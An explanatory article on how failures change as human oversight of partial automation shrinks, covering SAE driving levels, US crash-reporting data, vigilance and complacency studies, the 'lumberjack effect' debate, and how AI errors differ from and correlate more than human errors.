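# How Partial Automation Changes Failures as Human Oversight Is Removed

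## What is partial automation, and how are its failures counted?

Partial automation means giving a machine part of a task and leaving the rest to a person. An autopilot holds an aircraft's height and heading while the pilots handle everything else. A car keeps its lane and speed while its driver watches the road. The person's share can shrink in steps, from doing most of the work to watching the machine do it, then to stepping in when the machine signals that it needs help, and finally to nothing. As that share shrinks, both the number and the kinds of accidents change. A drowsy driver is less likely to drift off the road if the car steers, but nobody may be looking when the car misreads a lane marking. Most of the measurements come from driving, because cars have reached each of these steps on public roads and regulators and insurers have counted the crashes.

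The standard scale for driving automation has six levels, from 0 to 5. SAE International, the vehicle engineers' standards body, defines them in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which US regulators have adopted.

### One trip at six levels

A hypothetical commuter, Ana, travels from a quiet suburban street, along an interstate, to an office downtown. A ladder that fell off a truck lies across her lane on the interstate.

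At Level 0 Ana steers, brakes and watches the road, so she has to spot the ladder herself. Her car may still have automatic emergency braking, but SAE International leaves such crash avoidance features off the scale because they act only briefly, when danger arises. At Level 1 the car controls either the steering or the speed, but not both. With adaptive cruise control on, the car keeps its distance from the one ahead, while Ana still steers, watches the road and deals with the ladder.

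At Level 2 the car does both. Ana may not need to touch the wheel or pedals for twenty minutes, but she has to watch the whole time and must brake or swerve if the car does not, whether or not it warns her. This is supervised automation, in which the machine performs the task continuously while a person must watch and correct it. Ford's BlueCruise and General Motors' Super Cruise are Level 2 systems.

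Level 3 is the first level at which Ana may stop watching the road. On the interstate, in the conditions the maker built the system for, the car does all the driving and has to handle the ladder. Ana is now an on-call human, who stays in the driver's seat and must take the wheel when the car signals her to. On the suburban street and downtown, she drives as usual.

At Level 4, nobody needs to be ready to take over. Inside its operating domain (the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions the system may work in), the car steers, monitors the road and has to handle problems by itself. Ana is a passenger, and the car could also arrive empty to fetch her. The robotaxis of Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, are at this level. Level 5 would be the same without limits on where and when the car can drive itself. Level 3 cars are very rare and Level 5 cars do not exist, according to *Waymo's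 driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study summary from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US car insurers fund.

An automation level describes the feature in use, so the same car can be at Level 0 on Ana's street and at Level 2 ten minutes later. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide from Newly Possible, gives a shorter test, under which anyone who has to pay attention is still driving.

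### Similar software, different jobs

SAE's automation levels reflect what the maker intends, not how well the software drives. *Unsafe At Any Level* (Canellas and Haga, 2020) points out that SAE itself describes the levels as "assigned, rather than measured." Two cars could have the same cameras and much the same driving software but be two levels apart. A car is Level 2 if the maker sells it on the understanding that the owner will supervise, and Level 4 if the maker intends the finished product to drive alone. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's (NHTSA's) *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) treats even a prototype of such a Level 4 car, with a safety operator on board, as an automated driving system.

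Suppose the program makes the same mistake in both cars and fails to recognise the ladder. In the Level 2 car, the outcome depends on whether Ana looks up in time, while in the robotaxi there may be nobody to look up. In *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, the safety engineer Phil Koopman treats the supervisor's ability to intervene as the key to Level 2, and he warns that makers can have a strong incentive to blur the line between Level 2 and Level 4. Drivers who believe their car is nearly driverless have less reason to watch it.

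Canellas and Haga, who study how people work with automation, think the scale is at fault because its level names (partial, conditional, high) describe what the machine can do but not what the person needs to do the rest. At Level 2, the person does whatever engineers could not automate: watching, judging whether the system should be on at all, and taking over at once. They compare this to a two-person team in which only your teammate has read the instructions, you must finish the job without warning if your teammate stops, and any failure is your fault.

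SAE's answer is that the document classifies and imposes no requirements. That seems right as far as it goes, and the scale does settle who has the duty to watch. For Levels 0 to 2, NHTSA's public chart reads, "You drive, you monitor." But assigning a duty doesn't show that anyone performs it. SAE International defines a person's "role" as the expected role, so a driver who has stopped looking at the road still has the role of driver. People are poor at watching for long periods, so the criticism applies in full when a maker or a regulator treats the duty as a working safeguard.

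### The four parts of a failure distribution

Crashes per mile leaves out most of what changes when a machine takes over. A system's failure distribution is how often failures happen, what kinds they are, how severe they are, and how much they tend to occur together. An invented example shows why these parts need separate treatment. A fleet drives ten million miles without automation, then ten million more on the same roads with it.

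| Kind of crash | Crashes before | Share before | Crashes after | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car drifts out of its lane | 40 | 40% | 8 | 20% |
| Car runs into the vehicle ahead | 40 | 40% | 12 | 30% |
| Collision with crossing traffic | 15 | 15% | 12 | 30% |
| Car brakes for no reason, vehicle behind hits it | 5 | 5% | 8 | 20% |
| Total | 100 | 100% | 40 | 100% |

Total crashes fall by 60%, but crashes after needless braking rise from 5 to 8, and anyone in one of the three extra crashes is worse off because of the automation. The rate of collisions with crossing traffic falls by a fifth, but their share of all crashes doubles from 15% to 30% because the total falls faster. A headline reporting only the doubled share would be true, but it would mislead most readers into thinking these collisions had become more frequent.

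Severity can also change the result. If every death in this fleet came from a crossing crash, and those crashes stayed as deadly as before, deaths would fall by 20%, not 60%. The table also doesn't show how far failures occur together. Its row for braking crashes would be the same whether the eight crashes happened on eight scattered days or on one afternoon after a faulty software update. Cars that run the same program can fail together like this, while separate human drivers seldom do.

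The two columns of counts can be compared directly only because both periods cover the same ten million miles. For most companies, the US public has crash reports but not the miles driven, so it can work out only each count's share of the total.

### What the federal record contains

Most national data on these crashes come from the Standing General Order, which NHTSA first issued in 2021 and last amended in April 2025. It requires named companies, 106 by the agency's 2026 count, to report certain crashes. A crash qualifies if the automation was on at any moment from 30 seconds before the crash began until it ended, so it still counts if the driver grabs the wheel two seconds before impact.

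Which crashes must be reported depends on the level of automation. For a Level 2 car, NHTSA requires a report when someone dies or goes to hospital, when an air bag deploys, or when a pedestrian, cyclist or other person outside a car is struck. For Levels 3 to 5, which the order groups together, a crash also counts if a vehicle is towed away or property damage is likely to exceed $1,000. Smaller damage counts too if the automated vehicle struck something or was the only vehicle in the crash. The record therefore includes minor robotaxi crashes, such as clipping a bollard, that it would leave out for a Level 2 car.

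NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice renewing the programme, projects about 3,700 Level 2 crash reports a year and about 5,400 crashes at the higher levels. These figures don't show that supervised cars are safer, because Level 2 systems are on millions of vehicles, robotaxi fleets are tiny by comparison, and the reporting thresholds are different.

Companies also can't report crashes they don't know about, so the Level 2 count is best read as a minimum. A robotaxi operator learns of a crash at once from the car's sensors, but the maker of a Level 2 car may hear of one only from a customer, or never. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the agency's guide to the data, cautions that a maker with good remote data links may report more crashes than a rival for that reason alone.

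The 2025 amendment, in force since 16 June, introduced the $1,000 threshold, cut duplicate reports and gave companies until the following month to report minor crashes. NHTSA expects the damage limits to filter out many incidents in which another vehicle hits a stationary automated car. This suits an agency looking for defects, but it means that a drop in reports of such collisions after June 2025 may reflect the new rule rather than fewer crashes. In *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*, the US consumer organisation Consumer Reports welcomed the order's survival but objected that the new version does little about under-reporting by companies.

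The larger gap is exposure, the amount and kind of use over which failures are counted. Companies do not have to report their mileage or fleet size. In April 2026, IIHS asked NHTSA to require monthly mileage by location (IIHS, 2026). Auto Innovators, the carmakers' trade group, also says the data are of limited use for analysis without vehicle numbers or miles, though this does not mean its members want to publish those figures. NHTSA declined IIHS's request in May. It calls the order an early-warning mechanism, not a basis for "apples-to-apples" scorecards, and says it can ask for mileage when it investigates. That position is defensible for finding defects, since one strange crash can expose a fault even when mileage is unknown, but it leaves outsiders unable to tell whether failures are becoming rarer. Waymo voluntarily discloses its driverless mileage, and IIHS found no other company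 that did.

Companies may also ask the regulator to withhold three fields from the public: the software version, whether the car was inside its operating domain, and the narrative of what happened. The regulator still sees these fields. Outside researchers need the narrative because it is often the only record of what kind of failure occurred, and the software version would help them tell whether several crashes share a cause. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* accepts confidentiality for real trade secrets but objects that the order lets companies hide potentially critical details. IIHS asked that companies no longer be allowed to redact whole narratives, and noted that they redact even road names, which other crash databases publish.

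### Why the human side needs correcting too

Crash statistics for human drivers come mostly from police reports, but drivers don't report many crashes, often to protect their insurance premiums. IIHS estimates that around half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported. Among older estimates, a telephone survey that NHTSA sponsored in 1981 gave 47%, and one it completed in 2010 gave about 30%. The unreported crashes in both surveys mostly involved property damage. The true human crash rate is double the police figure if half of crashes are unreported, and about 1.4 times that figure if 30% are.

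A raw comparison therefore sets nearly every robotaxi crash, however minor, against only the human crashes that someone reported. To measure the distortion, IIHS reviewed the federal reports for 2021 to 2024 from Waymo, two other robotaxi companies (Cruise and Zoox) and some smaller operators. After removing hundreds of duplicates, its researchers excluded about a quarter of the incidents because the automation was off, the car was not on a public road, or no real crash had taken place. For each of the remaining 736, they asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They counted a crash if an air bag deployed, for example, but not if someone complained of pain and then left the scene. Only 22% met that standard, so comparing all 736 with police-reported human crashes would have overstated the robotaxis' crashes more than fourfold. IIHS used the filtered set when it found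 that Waymo's driverless cars crashed less often than people. Some filter is unavoidable, but this one is a judgement call, and other coders might draw the line elsewhere.

Severity also matters because a rate over all crashes mostly reflects minor ones, so it can improve even if deaths do not fall. In *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019*, Blincoe, Miller and colleagues (2023) estimated that crashes in the United States that year caused 36,500 deaths and 4.5 million injuries and damaged 23 million vehicles, or about 630 damaged vehicles for every death.

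Differences in road type can mislead just as badly. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that people crash once per million miles on interstates and four times per million in town, and that a Level 2 system has the same two rates. If owners use the system on interstates for 90% of its miles, it averages 1.3 crashes per million miles. If human driving is split evenly between the two road types, it averages 2.5. The system would look 48% safer even though it had prevented no crashes.

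Speed has a similar effect and also affects how badly people are hurt in a crash. A fleet that keeps to city streets at 25 miles an hour will have few deaths per mile compared with a national average that includes 70-mile-an-hour rural highways, whether its software is good or mediocre. Matching by city alone would not fix this, since a city has freeways as well as side streets.

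## Why do people miss more machine errors as the machine improves?

A Level 2 driver supervises a machine that rarely requires her to intervene, and psychologists knew this was a hard job long before cars could steer themselves. Lisanne Bainbridge, who studied the operators of industrial plants, described the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers regard the operator as unreliable, so they automate the easy work and leave her the rest. But the easy work kept her in practice, so when something unusual goes wrong and she has to take over, she is rusty even at the ordinary parts of the job. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely require intervention, may need the most spending on operator training.

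A machine can improve by making fewer errors at its existing job, which leaves the supervisor less to find, or by taking over more of the job, which leaves her less to do. Experimenters usually vary one of these at a time, and evidence about one doesn't settle the other. In both cases, the concern is that the miss rate, the share of machine errors the supervisor fails to correct in time, will rise. A higher miss rate doesn't necessarily mean more accidents. If a machine errs a tenth as often and its supervisor misses twice the share, the number of missed errors still falls by 80%.

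### When there is almost nothing to find

People get worse at watching the longer they do it, even if nothing else changes. The British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied this in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), because wartime radar operators seemed to miss submarines late in their watches. His volunteers watched a pointer step around a blank dial for two hours and pressed a key whenever it made a double jump. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second, after which the rate roughly levelled off. Most of the decline therefore came within the first hour, which is shorter than many motorway drives.

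Rarity alone makes people miss more of what they are looking for. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in pictures of cluttered objects, a task modelled on airport baggage screening. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. The tools were no harder to see, but people had learned that "nothing there" was nearly always the right answer, and they gave up each search sooner. If the result carries over to checking a machine's output, improving the machine from one error in ten to one in a hundred would roughly double the share of errors its checker misses. It may not carry over, because a picture search takes seconds and a supervisor watches a continuous process.

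Complacency means checking a machine less than its error rate warrants because it has usually been right. *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, 1993) reports the classic experiment. Participants used a simplified flight simulator, steering and managing fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. They had to catch any fault the system failed to correct. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. People with the constant system caught about 33% of its failures, compared with about 82% for people with the variable one. In a second experiment, participants only watched the gauges, and they caught nearly all the failures with either system.

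That second result limits any claim about supervisors in general, because steady automation did harm only when other work competed for attention. A catch rate also can't prove complacency, since a person who divides her attention sensibly among three tasks will be looking elsewhere when some of the failures happen. To show that she checked too little, an experimenter would have to record where she looked and compare that with how often the machine went wrong. The experiment also varied how steady the machine was, which isn't quite the same as how good it was.

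### Losing track and losing practice

A supervisor who looks at the right moment may still not understand what she sees. Situation awareness is the researchers' term for understanding what the system is doing and what it will do next. In *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, a talk for NASA, the psychologist Christopher Wickens (2021) distinguishes failing to notice that something is wrong from failing to understand what is wrong. He attributes the failure to understand partly to memory, because people remember what they did themselves better than what they watched a machine do.

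Wickens and his colleagues tested this with a simulated version of the robotic arm that astronauts operate. Participants used three camera views to move the arm past hazards to a target. They steered by hand, by hand with an orange line on the screen showing the correct path, or with an autopilot that followed the line. Participants had several hours of practice and six faultless trials. On the seventh, the experimenters fed in the wrong coordinates, so that the path led into a table, and the proximity warning also failed. While everything worked, people were fastest and most accurate with the autopilot. On the failure trial, the arm hit the table or entered a forbidden zone most often with the autopilot. The orange line alone gave some of the autopilot's benefit and did very little harm when it was wrong.

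A second experiment in the talk comes closer to showing that awareness is part of the cause. In it, 48 people with air traffic control experience managed traffic with an aid that recommended how to keep aircraft apart. The aid gave perfect advice for several sessions, then recommended a manoeuvre that would send an aircraft into the path of another. Performance dropped at this first bad recommendation, but much less among the half of participants who also had a side-on display of the aircraft's altitudes. They also answered questions about the traffic more accurately. Both groups had the same aid, so the amount of automation can't explain the difference. However, the display may have helped simply by making the conflict easier to see.

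Skill loss is harder to study in a laboratory because skills fade over months or years. In *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems* (1982), Colin Kessel and Wickens found that people who had first steered a simulated system by hand were later better at detecting faults in it under autopilot than people who had only trained as monitors. This finding concerns skills that people never gained, so it applies most directly to operators who start work after the machine arrives. Evidence that people lose skills they once had comes mainly from working pilots and clinicians.

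### Eighteen experiments pooled

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues pooled 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation, to learn what happens as a machine takes over more of a job. They ranked automation as higher if it reached a later stage of the work (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, carrying the action out) or did more within a stage. Because few of the papers reported effect sizes, the team ranked the conditions within each experiment, counted statistically insignificant differences as ties, and calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between two rankings that runs from −1 to +1.

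| What changed as automation increased | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation was associated with better routine work but worse recovery from failures. Wickens calls this pattern the lumberjack effect, because the higher the tree, the harder it falls. The results for workload and awareness were of borderline statistical significance.

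Tau measures how consistently two things move together, not how far they move, so a figure of −0.34 does not mean that people performed 34% worse or missed 34% more errors. Results also varied between experiments. Recovery got worse with more automation in five of the nine experiments that measured it. Awareness fell in five of eleven, showed no change in four, and rose in two.

The harm seemed to be concentrated where the machine goes from analysing the situation to choosing what to do. In the six experiments that compared automation on either side of that point, tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for recovery. Onnasch's team concluded that where recovery matters, people should keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions. The robotic arm experiment, one of the 18, fits this advice. So does *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance*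 (2014), which used a simulated weapons task in which the computer found and identified targets. People responded faster on a monitoring task when the pilot kept control of weapon release than under full automation. But only two of the six experiments measured recovery, so the −0.90 is weak support for a general design rule.

### Licensed crews in a nuclear control room

All but four of the 18 experiments used students. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study operators in nuclear plant simulators, therefore object to using the results to design power stations, though they accept that the results might hold for tasks a student can learn in a few hours. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they reviewed the other four experiments and found almost no support for the predicted pattern. Only one of the four, a study of air traffic controllers, had measured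 recovery from a breakdown, and it found no significant effect.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested eight licensed operating crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear plant. The crews worked through realistic procedures with a computer system that ran the steps at four settings, from fully manual upwards. During each run, a valve in the pressure relief system stuck open and the automated procedure could not continue. Crews had better situation awareness with more automation, and the experiment detected no change in workload or in how well they handled the failure. The lumberjack account predicts that crews with more automation would know less about the plant and cope worse.

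Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (the meta-analysis team) replied the same year with five objections in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA stands for degree of automation). The most relevant is that the valve failed while the computer system kept working. The lumberjack effect concerns automation that makes a mistake or becomes unavailable, and an aid that still works might well help people deal with a broken valve. Such an aid halts at the fault, which at least draws attention to it, whereas a car that fails to detect a ladder keeps going at 65 miles an hour.

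Wickens and colleagues' second objection was to the awareness measure. After each run, the crews rated how important various plant readings had been, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of experts. But an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open, they pointed out. They also noted that the crews reported more trouble staying in the loop as automation increased, as predicted. Eight crews might be too few to reveal a difference in performance. The study also didn't measure routine performance, so it could not have shown a trade-off between routine work and recovery.

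Jamieson and Skraaning answered most of these criticisms. To address the number of crews, they added data from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments. They calculated that this gave them a 94% chance of detecting an effect, but they still found none on response time or task performance. They defended their awareness measure by saying that nobody has properly validated any such measure for process control. They also said the crews may have complained because they disliked the new system or weren't used to it. Their reply on sample size is the strongest. Their defense of the awareness result fails because the lack of a validated alternative is no reason to think that rating importance after the event captures what a crew knew during it.

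The argument resumed in 2024, when a journal published fifteen commentaries on an article in which Jamieson and Skraaning said that researchers define automation failure too narrowly. In real accidents, the automation often works as designed on bad data from a faulty sensor. One of their firmest critics agreed and conceded that the stuck valve was representative of many real failures. She kept her other objections and added that the crews would have expected another stuck valve after the first. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the crews had not found the problem easy even on later runs. Some discovered the right remedy, others were slow to apply it, and some never solved the scenario. This answers the objection that the task became trivial, but the crews may still have expected the problem they struggled with, and surprise is central to the lumberjack account.

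The same critic pointed to a catalogue of 26 aircraft accidents and incidents involving automation, 58% of which she attributed to crews losing awareness of the situation. These cases show that trained professionals lose track of automated systems, but not that more automation makes this more likely, because the catalogue doesn't include the number of flights on which a crew noticed the problem in time. Crash reports that omit mileage have the same weakness.

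Both sides accept that automation usually helps while it works, but Wickens and colleagues call its effect on recovery in complex real workplaces an open issue. Settling it would take many expert crews and an aid that makes a single mistake, without warning, after a long period of reliable service. Wickens's air traffic experiment comes fairly close, and its experienced participants had trouble with the first bad recommendation. But it did not test a failure at a lower degree of automation, so it shows only that experienced people can miss a machine's first error, not that they miss more as the machine does more. The doubts about experts matter less for driving than for power stations, because a car owner with no special training is more like the students in the 18 experiments than like a licensed reactor crew.

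### What drivers do while the car steers

*Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) pooled 41 studies that compared manual driving with Level 2 automation, 19 on real roads and 22 in simulators, with 1,482 participants in total. It reported the differences between the two in standard deviations, where 0.2 is considered small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

Overall, supervising was no less mentally demanding than driving. The difference in workload was 0.04, too small to distinguish from zero, though results varied by measure. Physiological measures such as heart rate showed no difference. Reaction tests, in which drivers respond to a signal every few seconds, pointed to slightly more workload with the automation on (0.13), but slow reactions can come from boredom as well as from strain. Drivers rated manual driving as clearly more demanding (0.58) when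 they had a side task in both conditions, but the ratings did not differ when they had none. Vasta and Biondi suggest that underloaded drivers look for other things to do until their workload returns to the level they prefer. This would explain why average workload hardly changes, but the pooled comparisons don't test it directly.

On average, drivers pick up their phones more with the system on, by 0.28, but nearly all of that difference comes from three simulator samples, where it was 0.76. In the seven on-road samples it was 0.11 and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Vasta and Biondi also found signs of publication bias, meaning that studies with no effect may have gone unpublished, so the true average could be smaller still. Results from the long road studies are also mixed. Dunn and colleagues recorded two groups for at least a year, and a group of 30 did more visual and manual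 side tasks with the system on while a group of 120 did not. Reagan and colleagues followed ten drivers for four weeks and found no overall difference, but the drivers handled their phones more with the system on later in the study, which is consistent with growing complacency, though the sample was small.

The evidence on time at the wheel is equally mixed. In three of the studies, drivers' reactions slowed faster over the course of a drive when the automation was on, which is consistent with Mackworth's findings on dial-watchers. Other work found that reactions got quicker later in the automated drive, and Vasta and Biondi draw no conclusion.

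The evidence on where drivers look is much stronger. With the automation on, drivers looked less at the road and more at other things, by about half a standard deviation (0.51, 95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.73). The shift remained when Vasta and Biondi left out glances at the instrument panel, which a supervisor might have good reason to check. It did not differ significantly between roads and simulators, and they found no sign of publication bias. The size of the shift varied a good deal between studies, and they could only partly explain why. Looking away leads to a missed error only if the car goes wrong at that moment, and none of these pooled measures includes the errors that drivers missed. Finding out whether the extra glances cause deaths would require crash records from supervised cars.

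## How do AI errors differ from human errors?

The risk from a driver's glances away from the road depends on which errors the car makes and whether anything warns her of them. Experience with human drivers may be a poor guide to both. Schneier and Sanders (2025) argue in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* that society has built its safeguards around the mistakes people make. Casinos rotate their dealers because people make mistakes when they do one task for too long. Hospital staff mark the correct limb before an operation and count the instruments so that none stays inside the patient.

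These safeguards work because human mistakes are fairly predictable. According to Schneier and Sanders, people make mistakes in clusters and at the edge of their knowledge, make more of them when tired or distracted, and often say "I don't know" when they make them. To Schneier and Sanders, large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots, seem to make mistakes at random times and on any topic, in the same confident tone as their correct answers. Here is the contrast in its simplest form, extended to machines in general.

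| Property | People | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Where errors fall | Mostly on what people find hard | Sometimes on what people find easy |
| What warns of them | Tiredness, hesitation, "I don't know" | Often nothing |
| How they repeat | Different people mostly make different mistakes | Every copy can make the same mistake |
| How they respond to correction | Each person has to learn separately | One update changes every copy, but may not work |
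| Causes | Include alcohol, sleepiness and distraction | None of these |

Every row of the table needs caveats, and most of the evidence comes from pictures and exam questions rather than driving software. That evidence shows what machine errors can be like, but not how often a car will make them.

### Failing at what people find easy

*An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) contains 85 visual problems, such as counting tangled loops. Three people averaged 96.1%. The best of six leading models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, solved 10.6%, and none of the six solved any of the tangled-loop problems. These results show that models from 2026 still do far worse than people on some tasks, but not how common such tasks are, because the test concentrates on one weakness.

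Elsewhere, models and people mostly struggle with the same things. *CogToM* (2026) tests whether a model can work out what people believe, want or perceive. On most of its tasks, the models' accuracy was close to the rate at which two human experts agreed on the answer. But on some tasks where the experts agreed more than 90% of the time, the models averaged 30% to 80%. On the perception tasks, where the experts always agreed, the models scored below 30%.

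Models can also succeed where people fail, and human difficulty is a decent guide to model difficulty only on some tasks. *The Shared Word* (2026), a test of Dutch word puzzles, found that models generally did better on the puzzles that people found easier, but GPT-5.6 Sol still solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles on which all three human judgments were wrong. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of LLMs that grade pupils' short answers, found no reliable link between the questions that human graders disagree about and those the models grade badly.

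This makes supervision harder because supervisors naturally use their own sense of difficulty to decide when to pay attention. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes users who get a correct answer to one question and a confidently wrong answer to a similar-looking one. A driver who has watched her car handle twenty junctions may relax at the next because it looks the same to her, even if it differs in a way that affects the software.

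### Do people and image software misread the same pictures?

Two observers can be equally accurate and still fail on different pictures. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) uses a score called error consistency to measure how much their errors overlap. A score of 0 means no more overlap than chance, and 1 means they fail on exactly the same pictures. Suppose two observers each label 80 of 100 pictures correctly. If their errors were unrelated, we would expect both to be right on 64 pictures and both wrong on 4, so their results would match on 68. If their results match on 84 instead, that is halfway from 68 to 100, so their error consistency is 0.5.

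The experiment compared ten people with sixteen convolutional neural networks, the standard image-recognition software of the time. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose among 16 categories, such as car, dog or chair. Some pictures combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. On these, agreement between people scored 0.331, while agreement between people and ResNet-50, a widely used network, scored only 0.068. The networks agreed with each other more than people agreed with each other, and two networks with quite different designs scored 0.793.

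A year later, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues tested 52 models against 90 people on 17 sets of altered images, such as sketches, silhouettes and blurred photographs (*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, 2021). The best models were more accurate than people on most of the sets, but they still got different images wrong than people did. This difference narrowed in many cases when developers trained models on more images, up to about a billion.

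Newer evidence is mixed. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, reanalysed the human results by how much each alteration had reduced people's accuracy. Models trained on images together with text made the most human-like errors, but no model's errors were nearly as similar to people's as people's were to each other's. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, tested 45 models, 23 of them commercial. On 80 silhouettes, 34 models were more accurate than the ten human observers. Four of those 34, led by Claude Opus 4.6, erred as much like people as people err like each other. The other 30 had a median error-similarity score 22% below the human level.

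The two studies can both be right, because Xu's team tested older types of model. The four successes are modest evidence, since they come from one task with 80 pictures, and models that resembled people on one of the study's tasks often did not on another. The shortfall of the other 30 is also hard to interpret. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) explains that a model's error consistency with people must approach zero as its accuracy approaches 100%, because it has almost no errors left to share with them. A low score for a very accurate model therefore doesn't prove that its few errors are unlike people's.

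AI errors that differ from human errors can be useful, since a person is more likely to catch a mistake she would not have made herself. But she still has to look, and she needs some reason to look at the right time.

### What warns of an error?

Human drivers often show that they are in trouble by yawning, hesitating or admitting that they don't know the way. Software may give no such sign, and asking it to check itself doesn't reliably produce one. In *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026), vision models listed the items on a computer screen and then reviewed their own lists. They confirmed false entries at nearly the same rate as true ones, so the review brought no net improvement on that task. The review did help two of the three models on another set of images. A second, different model was better at signalling errors.

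A supervisor who spots one AI error has good reason to check the rest of the task. *CLASHarness* (2026) tested 15 recent models as agents, meaning programs that carry out tasks on a computer, and ran several checks on each task. Kimi K3, for example, passed 55.8% of the checks. If its failures had been independent, it would have passed every check on 6.5% of the tasks, but it did so on 21.8% because its failures were concentrated in fewer tasks. All 15 models showed the same pattern. These results cast doubt on Schneier and Sanders's claim that AI errors don't cluster, which would remove another warning for supervisors. However, Schneier and Sanders wrote about clustering by topic, and *CLASHarness* measured it within tasks.

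Asking an AI model the same question several times can reveal some kinds of error but not others. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) distinguished systematic error from erratic error. Suppose the correct answer to a multiple-choice question is A. A model that picks B every time has a systematic error, and one that picks B, then D, then A has an erratic one. Repeating the question exposes the erratic error because the answers differ, but it doesn't expose the systematic error because the model gives the same wrong answer each time.

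The team gave models science questions, programming tasks and safety questions, repeating each at least 30 times, and calculated what share of the total error was erratic. The models, all from 2025, included Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini. The erratic share grew as models reasoned longer or took more actions. This is partly because harder questions take longer, but longer attempts at the same question were also more erratic than shorter ones, though about equally accurate. Long reasoning is therefore a little like hesitation in a person, but it is more a sign of inconsistency than of a wrong answer.

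In the Qwen3 family of models, the erratic share of error fell with model size on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, although the rise was noisy. Larger models still made fewer errors. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. That seems a reasonable extrapolation for long and difficult tasks, but they note that systematic error could dominate if developers train a model towards a badly specified goal, which they did not test.

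### When many copies fail together

In a common-cause failure, several units fail together from the same cause. Engineers worry about this in backup systems, since two pumps provide little extra safety if the same flood stops both. Copies of a program share nearly everything. If the program can't recognise a ladder lying across a lane, every car that runs it has the same weakness, and the cars may fail in different cities on the same day. They won't fail in perfect unison, because two cars never encounter exactly the same scene.

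Running the same model again doesn't remove such a weakness. In *From Seeing to Reporting*, models that missed an object once tended to miss it again. On a scale where 0 means one attempt's result doesn't help predict the next and 1 means the result always repeats, scores for real objects ranged from 0.60 to 0.98. Scores for reports of objects that weren't there varied more, from 0.23 to 0.93.

Using a model from another company to catch errors helps less than one might expect, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models' answers on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard and 71 models' answers on 14,042 questions from another. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. If they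 had chosen among the wrong options at random, they would have agreed 13% and 33% of the time. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did accurate models from different companies.

Random choice is a weak comparison, though, because people will also fall for a question's one tempting wrong option. According to *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), raw agreement partly reflects such options. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, often an attractive one. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Shared errors harm the vote whether they come from the models or from the question, but only a comparison with people could show that the errors are peculiar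 to machines.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) had three LLMs (GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini) forecast the answers to 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while earlier research on human forecasters typically found correlations between 0.1 and 0.3. The human figures come from different questions and the models are now old, so the difference is only a rough estimate, but it is probably too large for these flaws to explain entirely.

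Even when agreement between pairs of models is low, all of them can fail on the same cases. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 maths problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and every model failed on the same 17, or 5.2%. Chen calculated that the correlations between pairs implied a rate of only about 2.3%. With so few cases, the true rate could be from 3% to 8%, and a handful of errors in the answer key would produce the same pattern. The result still illustrates why an average correlation is a poor measure of how often all the models fail together.

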